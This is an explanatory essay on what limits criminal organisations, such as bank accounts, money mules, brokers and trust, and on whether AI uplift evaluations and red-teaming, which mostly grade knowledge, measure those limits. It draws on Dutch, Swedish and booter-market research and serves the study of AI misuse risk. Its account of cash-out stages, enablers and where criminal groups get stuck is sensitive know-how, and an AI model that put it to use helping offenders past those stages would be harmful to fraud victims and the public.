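# What limits criminal organisations, and whether AI uplift evaluations test it

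## What a bottleneck is and what an uplift evaluation measures

AI developers and government institutes test whether AI systems would help someone commit a crime. An uplift evaluation is a test of this kind that estimates how much more an offender could achieve with an AI system than without it. Many uplift evaluations look at whether a model supplies useful knowledge, but research on organised crime gives some reason to doubt that criminal groups are short of knowledge.

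In an invented example, a group runs investment fraud by telephone and starts using an AI system to write its callers' scripts. The new scripts are better, and more victims agree to pay. But the group controls only a few bank accounts, and banks close them about as fast as it can find new ones. It already had more victims willing to pay than its accounts could handle, so the better scripts add nothing to its income. An evaluation that graded the scripts would accurately record a clear improvement in them, even though the group earned no more.

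### Criminal organisations and what limits them

A criminal organisation is a group or network of people who cooperate over time to make money from crime, whether or not it has a hierarchy. The telephone fraudsters are one, and so is a circle of cocaine importers who share some shipments and compete over others.

The words about hierarchy reflect a long dispute. In 1969 the American criminologist Donald Cressey described organised crime as something close to a bureaucracy, a pyramid with strict ranks and its own system of punishment. Later fieldwork mostly did not find this structure. *Criminal networks in a digitised world* (Leukfeldt, Kleemans and colleagues, 2019) reviews that work and adds cases from the Dutch Organised Crime Monitor, a long-running study of large police investigations. It concludes that pyramids exist in the Netherlands but are "the exception rather than the rule". In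 rich countries with strong states, offenders more often work in small, short-lived groups and change partners from one venture to the next. *Next Generation Organised Crime* (Bastrup-Birk, Frinking and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Dutch police, also describes fluid, decentralised trading networks.

Police data fit this picture less well. In *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026), Europol, the EU's police agency, classes 64% of the networks it considers most threatening as hierarchical, though it adds that many of them hand key functions to outsiders. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Europol selects networks for the threat they pose, and those that stay on its list longest tend to be the old, hierarchical ones.

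Members of a loose network are still not equals, because some have money, knowledge or contacts that others lack. Leukfeldt and colleagues argue that researchers should ask "Who is dependent on whom? And why?" instead of who is in charge. These questions are close to asking what a group is short of.

A constraint is anything a group needs and has only in limited supply. For the fraud group, bank accounts and callers who speak the victims' language are both constraints. The binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the one that would raise the group's output if it were loosened, while loosening the others would change little. In the invented case, the bottleneck is the accounts. If the group found fifty more, its income would rise until something else, perhaps callers, ran short and became the bottleneck. A group's bottleneck can therefore change, and two groups in the same trade can have different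 ones.

The first step in finding a bottleneck is to list everything the crime requires. A crime script does this by breaking the crime into the stages it must pass through, from preparation to spending the proceeds. For telephone fraud, the stages might be finding people to call, persuading them, receiving their payments, moving the money and spending it. Cash-out is the part of the script in which offenders turn stolen or fraudulently obtained value into money they can use, as when a thief exchanges stolen cryptocurrency for euros. At this point, fraud groups often rely on money mules, people whose bank accounts receive and pass on criminal money. An example is a student who lends out an account for a fee.

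Groups often leave some stages to other people, because they lack the capacity or because the risk is too high. Four terms describe that outside help:

- A specialist is a person hired for one skill, who may serve several criminal groups. A forger of identity papers is an example.
- A broker connects people or groups that would otherwise have no contact, such as a European buyer and a South American supplier.
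- A facilitator has a legitimate job and misuses it to help a criminal group, like a port worker who takes money to let smugglers reach a container.
- Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools, access or labour to other offenders. Europol gives the example of sellers who offer ready-made imitations of official websites for use in phishing.

Leukfeldt and colleagues call most of these people "enablers". Enablers often bridge the criminal and the legal world, and the division between those worlds creates what the Dutch researchers call "logistical bottlenecks". Few people can do what an enabler does, so a good one is hard to replace. Different groups also run into the same problems, so they tend to use the same enablers. Europol describes a case much like the invented one, except that the network had solved its problem. It defrauded millionaires through fake cryptocurrency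 investments and passed the laundering to two other networks, which recruited the money mules.

### Uplift depends on the outcome and the baseline

Uplift is the outcome an offender achieves with an AI system minus the outcome the same offender would achieve with the baseline. The baseline is whatever the offender would use without the AI system, such as a web search or a hired specialist.

The measured uplift depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. Suppose the fraud group's old scripts persuade 40 victims a month to pay and the AI-written ones persuade 60, but the group's accounts can take in only 30 payments a month. The uplift is then 20 a month in victims persuaded and zero in payments received. Both figures are correct, but only the second reflects the group's income.

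METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes a related distinction for ordinary work between the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, the time it saves on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the change in the value of what they produce. Someone can write ten times faster and produce nothing of extra value if writing wasn't the bottleneck. The third measure also allows for people rearranging their work, which complicates the fraud case. Once scripts take almost no effort, the group's writer might use the spare time to recruit money mules, so faster script writing would indirectly ease the bottleneck.

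The baseline can change the answer just as much. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as what a model adds beyond conventional tools. It calls for giving the comparison group web search and other ordinary resources, so that the test does not understate what people can do without the model. (It expresses uplift as a ratio instead of a difference, so the 20 extra victims above would be an uplift of 1.5.) Web search is a sensible baseline for a lone beginner, but a doubtful one for a group that can phone a specialist. The same model might show large uplift over web search and almost none over the specialist, or it might match the specialist at a hundredth of the price, which would be a different kind of uplift.

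Many tests have no baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues find that reports on red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, rarely include one. Red-teaming usually ends when the model produces the harmful text, without testing whether anyone could have used the text or found it elsewhere.

### Three ways to estimate uplift

The quickest method is to put questions to a model and grade its answers, without anyone trying to use them. Google, for example, asked experts to judge how accurately two versions of its Gemini model answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used graded answers for fraud. Such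 a test can include a baseline only through its marking scheme, for instance if a low grade means "no better than a basic web search".

In the second kind of test, the model does a task itself as an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The evaluator checks whether the agent completed the task. Computer security is well suited to this kind of test because a program can verify that an agent has broken into a practice system. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the length of the tasks that leading models complete unaided in its cyber tests has been doubling every few months. Such a result shows what the system can do alone. Estimating uplift also requires comparing it with what the offender could have done, or hired someone to do, without the system.

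Trials that compare people with and without AI, which researchers usually call human uplift studies, measure the difference directly. They randomly assign participants to a group with access to the model or a group with only the baseline, and set both groups the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model works alone. If the model alone does as well as the people using it, those people were mostly passing on its output and their skill hardly mattered.

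These trials are slow and few. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. They discussed 16 studies, of which 15 were randomised trials. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Biology was the most common main subject, with six studies. Seven of the 16 tried in some way to estimate the worst an attacker could do with a model. The experts did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons.

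Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to defraud real pensioners, so all trials of this kind use a harmless stand-in task, in the hope that success at it predicts success at the crime. It is fairly easy to imagine a stand-in for persuading a victim, but harder to imagine one for keeping a dozen money mules loyal.

### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers run many of these evaluations on their own models before release. Government institutes and research organisations such as RAND run others. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues carried out a human uplift study at RAND, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). They urge regulators to make developers report the uplift their models provide.

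Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged for the first time that one of its models had reached Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

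In March 2025 Anthropic amended its scaling policy to add a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the ability of moderately resourced states to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, provides for risk reports and outside review of them.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes these company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The two state laws require developers to report publicly on safety evaluations, and the EU act requires evaluation of the most capable models, as Paskov and colleagues note.

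The thresholds described above concern weapons and cyberattacks, while fraud and other crime for profit get less formal treatment. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* sets out a programme of work on criminal misuse that draws on the government's own experts in serious crime. The programme's stated purpose is to build evidence for later decisions, including which safeguards to place on models. If evaluations of crime measure the wrong thing, the main harm at this stage would be to misinform decisions that governments have not yet made.

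### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that many uplift evaluations measure knowledge, while organised groups face other limits. A group that can hire a specialist or rent a tool on the criminal market can already get knowledge it lacks, so a model that supplies the same knowledge replaces a purchase. That may save the group some money, but it does not provide a trustworthy partner, a corrupt official or a bank account. If this is right, a high score on a knowledge test overstates how much the model would help such a group. A low score can also mislead, because a model that teaches the group nothing new might still help with recruitment or bookkeeping. Mai and colleagues at the UK institute cite earlier research suggesting that tests of capability alone can misjudge risk because they leave out cost, barriers to entry and scale.

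The Dutch evidence gives the hypothesis only partial support. Most of the cybercrime networks in the studies that Leukfeldt and colleagues review lacked technical skills among people they knew, but could buy them through online meeting places. However, the same researchers list scarce expertise as one reason enablers are hard to replace, which suggests that knowledge is a bottleneck for some groups. Some of that expertise is probably tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from each other and find hard to write down, such as a con artist's sense of when a victim is about to hang up. A model's written answer may not convey it. The argument that offenders can buy the skills they lack also doesn't apply to a lone offender with no contacts, who cannot hire anyone.

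The rival hypothesis is that AI agents supply labour as well as knowledge, so the old list of constraints may no longer hold. Researchers drew up that list by studying groups in which people did all the work. A group with an agent that can talk to victims and keep the accounts needs fewer staff, so fewer people might steal from the group or inform on it. The UK AI Security Institute warns that agents "may enable persistent large-scale criminal activity" without human oversight, and Europol expects AI to lower barriers to entry and to automate parts of criminal work. Both statements are at least partly forecasts. Tests have shown that Astra can work through an attack unguided, though in a field where nearly all the work happens on computers.

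The two hypotheses can both be partly true. Knowledge tests might miss what limits today's groups, and agents might remove some of those limits. If so, evaluators would need to test whether agents can do the work at the stages where groups get stuck. The telephone fraudsters already have more victims than they can collect payments from, so having an agent make every call would not help them. Their income would rise at once if an agent could recruit and control money mules.

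## How researchers work out which constraint binds

Outsiders can rarely see a group's bottleneck directly, because they do not know things like how many bank accounts a fraud group controls or how many victims it has waiting. The group may never have counted them either. Researchers therefore use simple models of how the stages of a crime fit together, and look for signs of which stage limits the group.

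Both models below need a crime script to start from. The National Police of the Netherlands (2022), for example, divide the cocaine trade into six stages: acquisition, import, storage, getting what production requires, production, and sales.

### Two models of a crime

In the capacity model, each stage can handle only so much in a given time, and the group's output is the smallest of these capacities:

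output = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Here cᵢ is the capacity of stage i. Suppose a cocaine importer's suppliers can provide 500 kg a month, its port contacts can get 100 kg through, and its buyers will take 300 kg. The importer sells 100 kg a month. With more port contacts it could sell more, but its buyers would still take only 300 kg, so even unlimited access to the port would at most triple sales.

The chain model suits crimes in which each attempt may fail. An attempt succeeds only if it gets through every stage, so its chance of success is a product:

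P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the chance of completing stage i after completing the earlier ones. Because pᵢ cannot exceed 1, improving stage i can multiply P by at most 1/pᵢ.

Suppose an offender has a 0.8 chance of knowing how to do the crime, a 0.5 chance of finding a reliable accomplice and a 0.1 chance of getting the money out. Then P is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, or one success in 25 attempts. An AI system that supplied perfect knowledge would raise the first figure to 1 and P to 0.05. Doubling the chance of getting the money out to 0.2 would instead raise P to 0.08.

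Doubling any factor doubles the product, so doubling the middle figure would also give 0.08. The last stage matters most because it has the most room to improve. Perfecting it would multiply P by ten, while perfecting the first stage would raise P by only a quarter.

This arithmetic assumes the AI system helps at only one stage. If it improved all three by a quarter, P would rise to about 0.078, nearly as much as from doubling the last stage. An evaluator who finds only modest help at each stage could therefore have found a large uplift overall.

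The expected number of successes also depends on the number of attempts, N. It equals N × P, so 100 attempts at P = 0.04 give four expected successes. An AI system that reduced the resources needed for each attempt, so that the offender could make 1,000, would raise that to 40 without improving any of the odds.

The formula holds until the offender runs out of capacity at some stage. Of those 1,000 attempts, 400 reach the last stage. If the offender can handle only 100 there, ten succeed. Perfect knowledge would send 500 attempts to the last stage, but still only ten would succeed. The knowledge that raises a small operator's successes from four to five would therefore add none for a large operator already at this limit.

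An online fraudster loses almost nothing when a phishing email fails, but when a shipment fails, the smugglers lose the load and some of them may be arrested. Being able to repeat attempts easily therefore helps online fraudsters much more than smugglers.

Both models leave out substitution. An importer with no port contacts might pay another group to bring the drugs in. A stage's capacity has to include whatever the group can buy, which is one reason researchers study criminal markets so closely.

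### Signs that something is scarce

Price is one sign of which constraint binds. If a service sells for far more than it costs to provide, probably too few people can provide it, or too few dare to. A low price suggests the opposite. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, so lack of technical skill is unlikely to stop anyone who wants a basic attack.

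Whether a price is high depends on the buyer. In *OMEGA*, a study of Swedish court cases, Ursing, Konopka and Moeller (2024) report that subscriptions for specially secured phones cost up to €2,200 a year. That might deter a street dealer, but not a group that imports cocaine by the hundred kilos.

Researchers also look for specialists whom many groups share, like the enablers in the Dutch cases. In the booter market, some smaller services depend on the infrastructure of larger ones. Sharing alone doesn't show that specialists are scarce, because a forger who works for ten groups may be the only good one available, or may be cheap and have time to spare. Scarcity is more likely if the groups also pay high prices or wait their turn.

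Bribery and threats are risky, so a group that uses them probably has no easier way to get what it wants. Eligh (2026), in *The new drug world*, notes that synthetic drugs need no particular climate or harvest. Their trade relies on weaknesses in global transport and on corrupt people who work between the legal and illegal economies, and Eligh argues that trafficking would be minor without them. The Swedish court files contain cases of criminal groups infiltrating public agencies. But a bribe may buy protection from arrest rather than greater output, in which case it is weak evidence of what limits the group's sales.

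Researchers can also infer what a group lacks from its legal but expensive choices. In 34 of the Swedish cases, Ursing and colleagues found that members had moved to Spain to serve the network there, often along trafficking routes. The researchers point out that meeting in person builds trust between trading partners better than other contact does. The moves therefore suggest that messages alone did not build enough trust.

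### What happens after a removal

Police sometimes create something close to an experiment by removing a specialist or service that a criminal group uses. If what they removed was scarce, the group's output should fall and stay down until the group finds a replacement.

In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues found that over half of the seized sites came back, after a median of one day. After a second wave of 13 seizures in May 2023, all the sites returned, after a median of two days. The revived sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than before. Worldwide attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave and hardly at all after the second, and the overall effect lasted six weeks at most.

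Individual booters could easily replace their websites but found it much harder to win back their customers. The market still recovered, perhaps because customers went to competitors, as they had after earlier takedowns.

A much cheaper measure had targeted demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning that such attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, though the effect faded soon after the adverts ended. At least in Britain, the number of willing customers seems to have limited the trade more than the supply of attacks did.

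For most organised crime, researchers have no such record of output, so they simulate removing people from a network. For *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot built a model of cannabis growing in the Netherlands from police intelligence and arrest records covering 2008 to 2012. According to Public Safety Canada's summary of the study in *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), they first mapped the roles that growing requires. Many people could fill some roles, but three looked hard to fill: the coordinator, the owner of a shop selling growing equipment, and specialists such as the person who tampers with the electricity supply.

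They then simulated five ways of removing people. Two targeted the best-connected members, two targeted members with valuable skills or roles, and one chose members at random. They also tried three rules for how the network might replace the people it lost. None of the five strategies broke the network, and some left it more efficient, probably because the original network was badly organised and had never been under pressure to improve.

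Other network studies mostly agree. Soudijn, Vermeulen and van der Leest (2022), in *When encryption fails*, analysed 4,158 accounts used to discuss synthetic drug trafficking on a seized encrypted phone service. Three-quarters belonged to a single connected network, and the researchers concluded that removing the central accounts would hardly affect it. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes a model in which interventions sometimes make networks temporarily more active.

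Duxbury and Haynie (2020) found more mixed results in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, where they simulated attacks on an online drug market using records of 16,847 exchanges between 7,295 users. Removing key traders worked if the attack was large. When an attack could reach only a small part of the market, flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more trade. That would make sense if buyers lack reliable information about whom to trust, although a simulation can't show whether they do.

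These results depend partly on the replacement rules the modellers chose. Removal also tests whether a group needs something, not whether more of it would help. If police arrested all the invented importer's suppliers, its sales would drop to zero, even though its suppliers were never the bottleneck. A lasting fall after a removal is therefore weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it seems. A quick recovery is more informative, because it suggests that replacements are easy to find and that an AI system offering the same service would add little.

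### Cybercrime as a start-up

A group's bottleneck can change as it grows. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, address this by treating cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. They developed a framework from case studies that follows a type of crime from its beginnings to the point where it stops growing. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, set it out as six steps and use it to study how cybercriminals adopt AI. Booters can illustrate each step:

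1. Preconditions must exist before anyone can try the crime. Many booter attacks rely on badly configured devices across the internet that amplify traffic.
2. Barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill or equipment, keep newcomers out. Booter customers face almost none. Running a booter takes more, and many operators were customers first.
3. Pathways to scale are ways of growing beyond the first experiments. Booter operators sell subscriptions to the public, and the larger ones also supply smaller booters.
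4. Bottlenecks inhibit that growth. When PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, their revenue fell significantly and they turned to cryptocurrency.
5. Defenders may be absent or ineffective, which lets the crime spread. Against booters, security companies filter out many of the simpler attacks and police seize domains.
6. Saturation sets a hard limit. Hughes and colleagues expect that greater automation of denial-of-service attacks would set operators competing for the same vulnerable machines and customers.

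The framework separates barriers to entry from bottlenecks. Someone who cannot write malicious code faces a barrier to entry, while an established group that has the code but can't collect its customers' payments faces a bottleneck. A test of whether an AI model supplies knowledge mostly concerns barriers to entry. According to Hughes and colleagues, a key obstacle to growth in many cybercrime businesses is automating the dull work of administration, cashing out and customer service.

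A malware gang also cannot raise venture capital, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits, as the framework's creators point out on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. A tool that makes experiments cheaper might therefore help such a gang more than it would help a well-funded legal company.

The framework gives no numbers, and its categories overlap. PayPal's closure of the booters' accounts was both a bottleneck and an action by a defender. Two analysts could classify it differently and draw different conclusions about what to test. The framework seems more useful as a list of places to look than as a way to rank what they find.

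### Asking the experts

Rankings exist for organised crime in general, but they rest on opinion. Sleipnir, a tool of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), rates criminal groups on 12 attributes that experts consider important for success. Ratcliffe, Strang and Taylor (2014), in *Assessing the success factors of organized crime groups*, gave the same 12 attributes to intelligence specialists at a 2011 conference in Nashville. Of the 163 completed forms, 157 were usable; 120 of these came from people working in the United States, 20 from Canada, 13 from elsewhere, and four from people who did not say.

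The survey was a Q-sort, in which people rank items against each other. Each respondent had to score one attribute +3, two +2, three +1, three −1, two −2 and one −3. This kept respondents from rating everything "extremely important", a common problem with ordinary rating scales.

Cohesion, meaning strong bonds between members, ranked first among both American respondents, with an average score of 1.68, and non-North American respondents, at 1.38. Canadians ranked the corruption of public officials first, at 1.50, and cohesion second. Americans ranked corruption ninth, at −0.36. The table shows the rankings of five of the 12 attributes, alongside earlier rankings from the RCMP's own focus groups.

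| Attribute | United States | Canada | Elsewhere | RCMP focus groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Corruption | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Discipline | 2 | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| Violence | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Money laundering | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The two exercises differed sharply on cohesion, and they also used different methods. The RCMP's groups spent about three hours comparing attributes in pairs, while imagining that they had to invest their pensions in the criminal group most likely to make money and survive. The Nashville respondents had 10 to 15 minutes and an alphabetical list with cohesion at the top.

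Rankings also varied by the analyst's employer. Specialists in American state agencies and other regional bodies ranked money laundering second, while those in local agencies ranked it tenth. The difference held in a regression that controlled for experience and for working in the United States. Ratcliffe and colleagues offer two explanations, which the survey cannot distinguish. Local and regional agencies may deal with different kinds of criminal group, or they may see different sides of the same groups, with regional analysts seeing money pass through accounts and local analysts seeing violence in the street.

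The survey has two further problems as evidence about bottlenecks. It asked what makes groups successful, but an attribute can be essential without being scarce. It also did not include technical knowledge in its list of attributes. The nearest was "intelligence use", which covers watching the police and rivals and finding new targets. The high score for cohesion fits the idea that trust is a bottleneck, but respondents could not say that technical knowledge mattered more.

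### What each source of data leaves out

Research on organised crime has traditionally relied on police files, which describe people whom the police investigated or caught. Ursing and colleagues note that these people may be less careful or less competent than those who got away.

Such selection can mislead researchers about which constraint binds. In an invented example, half of all groups employ relatives and half employ strangers, and police catch 10% of the first kind and 40% of the second. Four-fifths of the groups in the files will then have employed strangers. A researcher who reads only the files may conclude that criminals can hardly ever find trusted staff, because most of the groups that employed relatives were never caught and so are missing from the files.

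The choice of court record can also affect who appears central to a criminal network, an effect Berlusconi (2013) examined. This is because different records preserve different parts of the wiretap evidence. A leader who avoids the telephone may look marginal in all of them.

Intercepted encrypted chats reduce the problem, because police collect messages from everyone on the service, including people they had never suspected. *Legal Aspects of the EncroChat Operation* (Oerlemans and van Toor, 2022) reports that French police gathered more than 120 million messages from 60,000 users of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service. Users believed nobody else could read their messages, so they presumably wrote more frankly than suspects speak.

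Chat data still cover only people who chose to buy such a phone. Much of the research also relies on chats from court cases, which reintroduces some of the old selection bias. The Swedish project covers 139 district court cases with 782 defendants, and prosecutors presented only selected messages at trial. Chats probably also underrepresent trust, since partners who settle matters face to face leave little in writing.

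Forums are easier to study on a large scale. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They began with 97,895 threads that started between November 2022 and December 2025 and mentioned AI-related terms. But many forum users are beginners or people advertising things. Closed groups of experienced offenders have less reason to discuss their work there, and the researchers say their study does not focus on serious organised crime.

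The researchers also tried using a language model to find threads in which someone said AI had helped them overcome an obstacle. The model picked out 106, but its specific labels were wrong in almost every case, so they did not use the counts. The selected threads were also misleading on their own, because the model mostly found the AI-assisted programming the researchers had asked about and missed more common uses.

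Leaked records can show what people did rather than what they said they did. Researchers have used leaked booter databases and test purchases to estimate attacks and income, and found that most booters earn trivial sums while a few make thousands of dollars a month. A leaked customer list can reveal where sales stop growing. However, leaks come from services that somebody managed to break into or had a reason to expose, and these may not be typical.

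Interviews are the best way to learn why an offender gave up on a plan, because databases seldom record the reason. Many interviews take place in prison, so they share the selection problem of police files, and offenders may also misremember or flatter themselves. Interviews with police avoid this self-flattery but are subject to the same differences of viewpoint that appeared in the Sleipnir survey.

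Researchers need to be particularly careful when using security companies' reports to judge how much skill offenders need. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that almost every cybercrime gets described as sophisticated, and explain the incentives for describing ordinary events this way. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attacker was highly skilled. Anyone relying on such accounts would overestimate how much expertise offenders need, and therefore how much an AI system that supplied it would help them.

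Combining sources with different biases helps. Vu and colleagues used web traffic, attack records from several organisations, the booters' own statistics and online conversations, and all their attack data pointed to a short-lived effect. Few other crimes leave so many independent records. Even the best combination misses people who wanted to start a criminal group and never managed it, because they appear in no police files and sell nothing on forums. If a lack of knowledge stopped them, research on existing groups will underestimate how much knowledge matters.

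## How criminal groups get skills they lack

Instead of learning a skill it lacks, a criminal group can hire a specialist, ask a broker to find one, or buy a finished product that does the work. Each route suits some skills better than others.

### Hiring a specialist

One of the 30 Dutch police investigations that Leukfeldt and colleagues analysed in 2019 concerned a group, mainly Romanians living in the Netherlands, that stole from bank customers by using altered card readers. None of its five core members had technical knowledge. Through criminal contacts, one of them met a technician in Britain who adapted the readers, told the group how to use them and managed the database of stolen card data. The technician did the same kind of work for other groups.

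A rare skill can also be the basis of a criminal career in the drug trade. Leukfeldt and colleagues describe earlier Dutch research in which offenders advanced by specialising, particularly in producing and trafficking drugs. Offenders told each other who had which skills, and new groups then sought those people out. A drug technician can therefore get several customers without advertising, although the research does not give a typical number.

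*It's Who You Know, Not What You Know*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, similarly lists money launderers, document forgers and hackers among the people who serve many groups. It also cites a 2014 Home Office study that classed only 12% of offenders as specialists. The two claims are compatible because the Home Office was counting people who stick to one type of crime, while a forger who supplies both drug traffickers and people smugglers has one skill but works in two criminal markets.

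Criminal groups hire some people for their access rather than their skill. *Organized Financial Cybercrime*, a literature review by Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues (2020), distinguishes professionals, who sell a service to many groups, from recruits, whom one group brings in for a particular job. The technician in Britain was a professional. A bank employee who raises a customer's withdrawal limit is usually a recruit, and the group needs that person's position in the bank. An AI system might replace some of the technician's work, but it would not give the group the access that comes with the employee's job.

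Technical help can be easier to hire than other criminal help because much of it looks legal. Bijlenga and Kleemans (2018), in *Criminals seeking ICT-expertise*, studied five Dutch cases in which offenders turned to companies and employees working in a grey area of the IT sector. Offenders and experts often discussed criminal cooperation from their first contact, and the expert's skills mattered more than any existing relationship. The 2020 review suggests this is because an expert who modifies software need not know what the customer will use it for, and can later deny having known. Five cases are too few to show how common this pattern is, but they suggest that social ties matter less for hiring a programmer than for most other criminal hiring.

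### Brokers and structural holes

A criminal group can only hire a specialist it can find. The Dutch criminologists Edward Kleemans and Christianne de Poot use the term "social opportunity structure" for the social ties that give a person access to profitable crime. They analysed how 92 people started in organised crime. According to a summary by Leukfeldt and colleagues, people got involved through friends and relatives, jobs, hobbies, financial setbacks and deliberate recruitment. A substantial share started late in life, partly because some opportunities only arise then. Someone who has worked in freight for twenty years, for instance, knows people whom a teenage offender is unlikely to know.

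People, including offenders, mostly know others from their own town, trade or ethnic group. The sociologist Ronald Burt called the gap between two clusters of contacts a structural hole.

An invented network of five people shows why a structural hole gives one person power. Anna and Ben run a phishing group in Amsterdam. Dan and Eva write software in another country. Chris knows all four, but neither Anna nor Ben knows Dan or Eva, so the two pairs can reach each other only through Chris. Chris can therefore charge for introductions, and if the police arrest Chris, the phishing group loses its programmers.

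Chris's position as broker is also fragile. If Anna meets Dan by chance, she can reach Eva through him, and Ben can reach both programmers through her. One new tie gives all four pairs a way around Chris, so a broker has good reason to keep customers and suppliers apart. This fragility fits the Dutch finding that offenders often depend on a key person at first and later work without that person, once they have their own contacts.

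The Canadian criminologist Carlo Morselli studied brokerage in criminal careers, including that of the British cannabis smuggler Howard Marks. He argued that Marks succeeded partly because he linked people who were not otherwise connected. McCarthy-Jones and Turner, in *Dark Networks, Transnational Crime and Security*, distinguish brokers whose effect on a network is transactional from those whose effect is transformational. In the invented case, Chris would probably be a transactional broker when passing on a single order, and a transformational one if the introductions led the two sides to start a new business together.

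One of the 30 Dutch investigations involved a broker of this kind. A cocaine network of about 50 people used two hackers to help find its containers in port. The hackers were foreigners whom a Dutch bank had hired to develop its systems, so they were unlikely to meet cocaine importers normally. One person connected the two sides, and the investigators never learned how or why. The network had plenty of money and staff, but it might not have found the hackers without that introduction.

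Online forums should make brokers less necessary, because a stranger can post a question that any member can answer. According to the 2020 review, the broker's role has shrunk in some cases, but networks still contain a few people whom the others depend on.

### How phishing and malware networks grew

The best counts of how cybercriminals find each other come from Leukfeldt, Kleemans and Stol's *Origin, growth and criminal capabilities of cybercriminal networks* (2016). They had already studied 18 Dutch networks that attacked bank customers with phishing or malware. They then added nine networks from Britain, ten from the United States and three from Germany, and could establish how 21 of these 22 had grown.

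Sixteen of the 21 networks grew mainly through social ties. Eight of those relied on social ties alone, and eight also used forums to recruit specialists. The other five grew mainly through forums. Most of the Dutch networks also recruited through people they knew. According to NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, members seemed to prefer partners from the physical world, such as people from the same neighbourhood or prison.

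These figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers read police files for the Dutch cases but reconstructed the foreign ones from interviews with investigators and prosecutors, plus any court documents they could get. They found the cases through contacts in national cybercrime units, which probably see more of the large, technical networks than local police do. All the cases are at least twelve years old.

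The Dutch networks needed only one person with technical expertise to carry out their attacks, and that person could be a core member or a hired specialist. Most core members were offenders with long records of financial crime who wanted easy money and had not set out to become cybercriminals.

In *Cybercriminal networks in the UK and Beyond*, Lusthaus, Kleemans and colleagues examined ten closed investigations and found a common division between the people who handled the attack or scam and the people who handled the money. If an AI system did the technician's job, such a network would need one fewer person on the attack side but just as many money mules. The AI system would matter much more to a group that could not start because it had never found a technician.

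Buying a skill also doesn't prove that a group lacks it. The three core members of one London network had all taken computing-related degrees, yet they bought their malware on a forum. They may have been unable to write it, or they may have decided, as a legitimate company might, that buying was quicker. Another network wrote its own malware. Two of its four core members got to know each other in an online chat group for advanced programmers and, according to the investigator, never met in person. They found two more coders through other forums.

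### A simulation in which every role must be filled

van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2024), in *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency*, turned the need for several skills into a mathematical model. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people tend to switch to whatever pays better. Each simulated person has one fixed role, such as production, distribution or management, and chooses whether to take part in crime. A crime that needs R roles pays a participant

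payoff = b × s₂ × s₃ × … × s_R − c

Here b is the benefit, c is the cost, including the risk of arrest, and each s stands for one of the other roles, with a value of 1 if the person in that role takes part and 0 if not. If any of these people refuses, the product is zero and the participant still bears the cost. Anyone who stays out neither gains nor loses anything.

If half the people in each role are willing, someone who needs two partners will find both willing a quarter of the time, so taking part breaks even when the cost is a quarter of the benefit. With three partners, the fraction falls to an eighth. For a crime with R roles, it is 1/2^(R−1), so each extra role halves the break-even cost. Software that did one of the jobs in a three-role crime would therefore raise the break-even cost from a quarter of the benefit to a half.

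The simulated groups were hard to start and hard to stop. In one example, established criminality lasted until the cost reached about 56% of the benefit, then collapsed. It came back only after the cost fell to a lower threshold. This dependence on the past is the "hysteresis" in the title.

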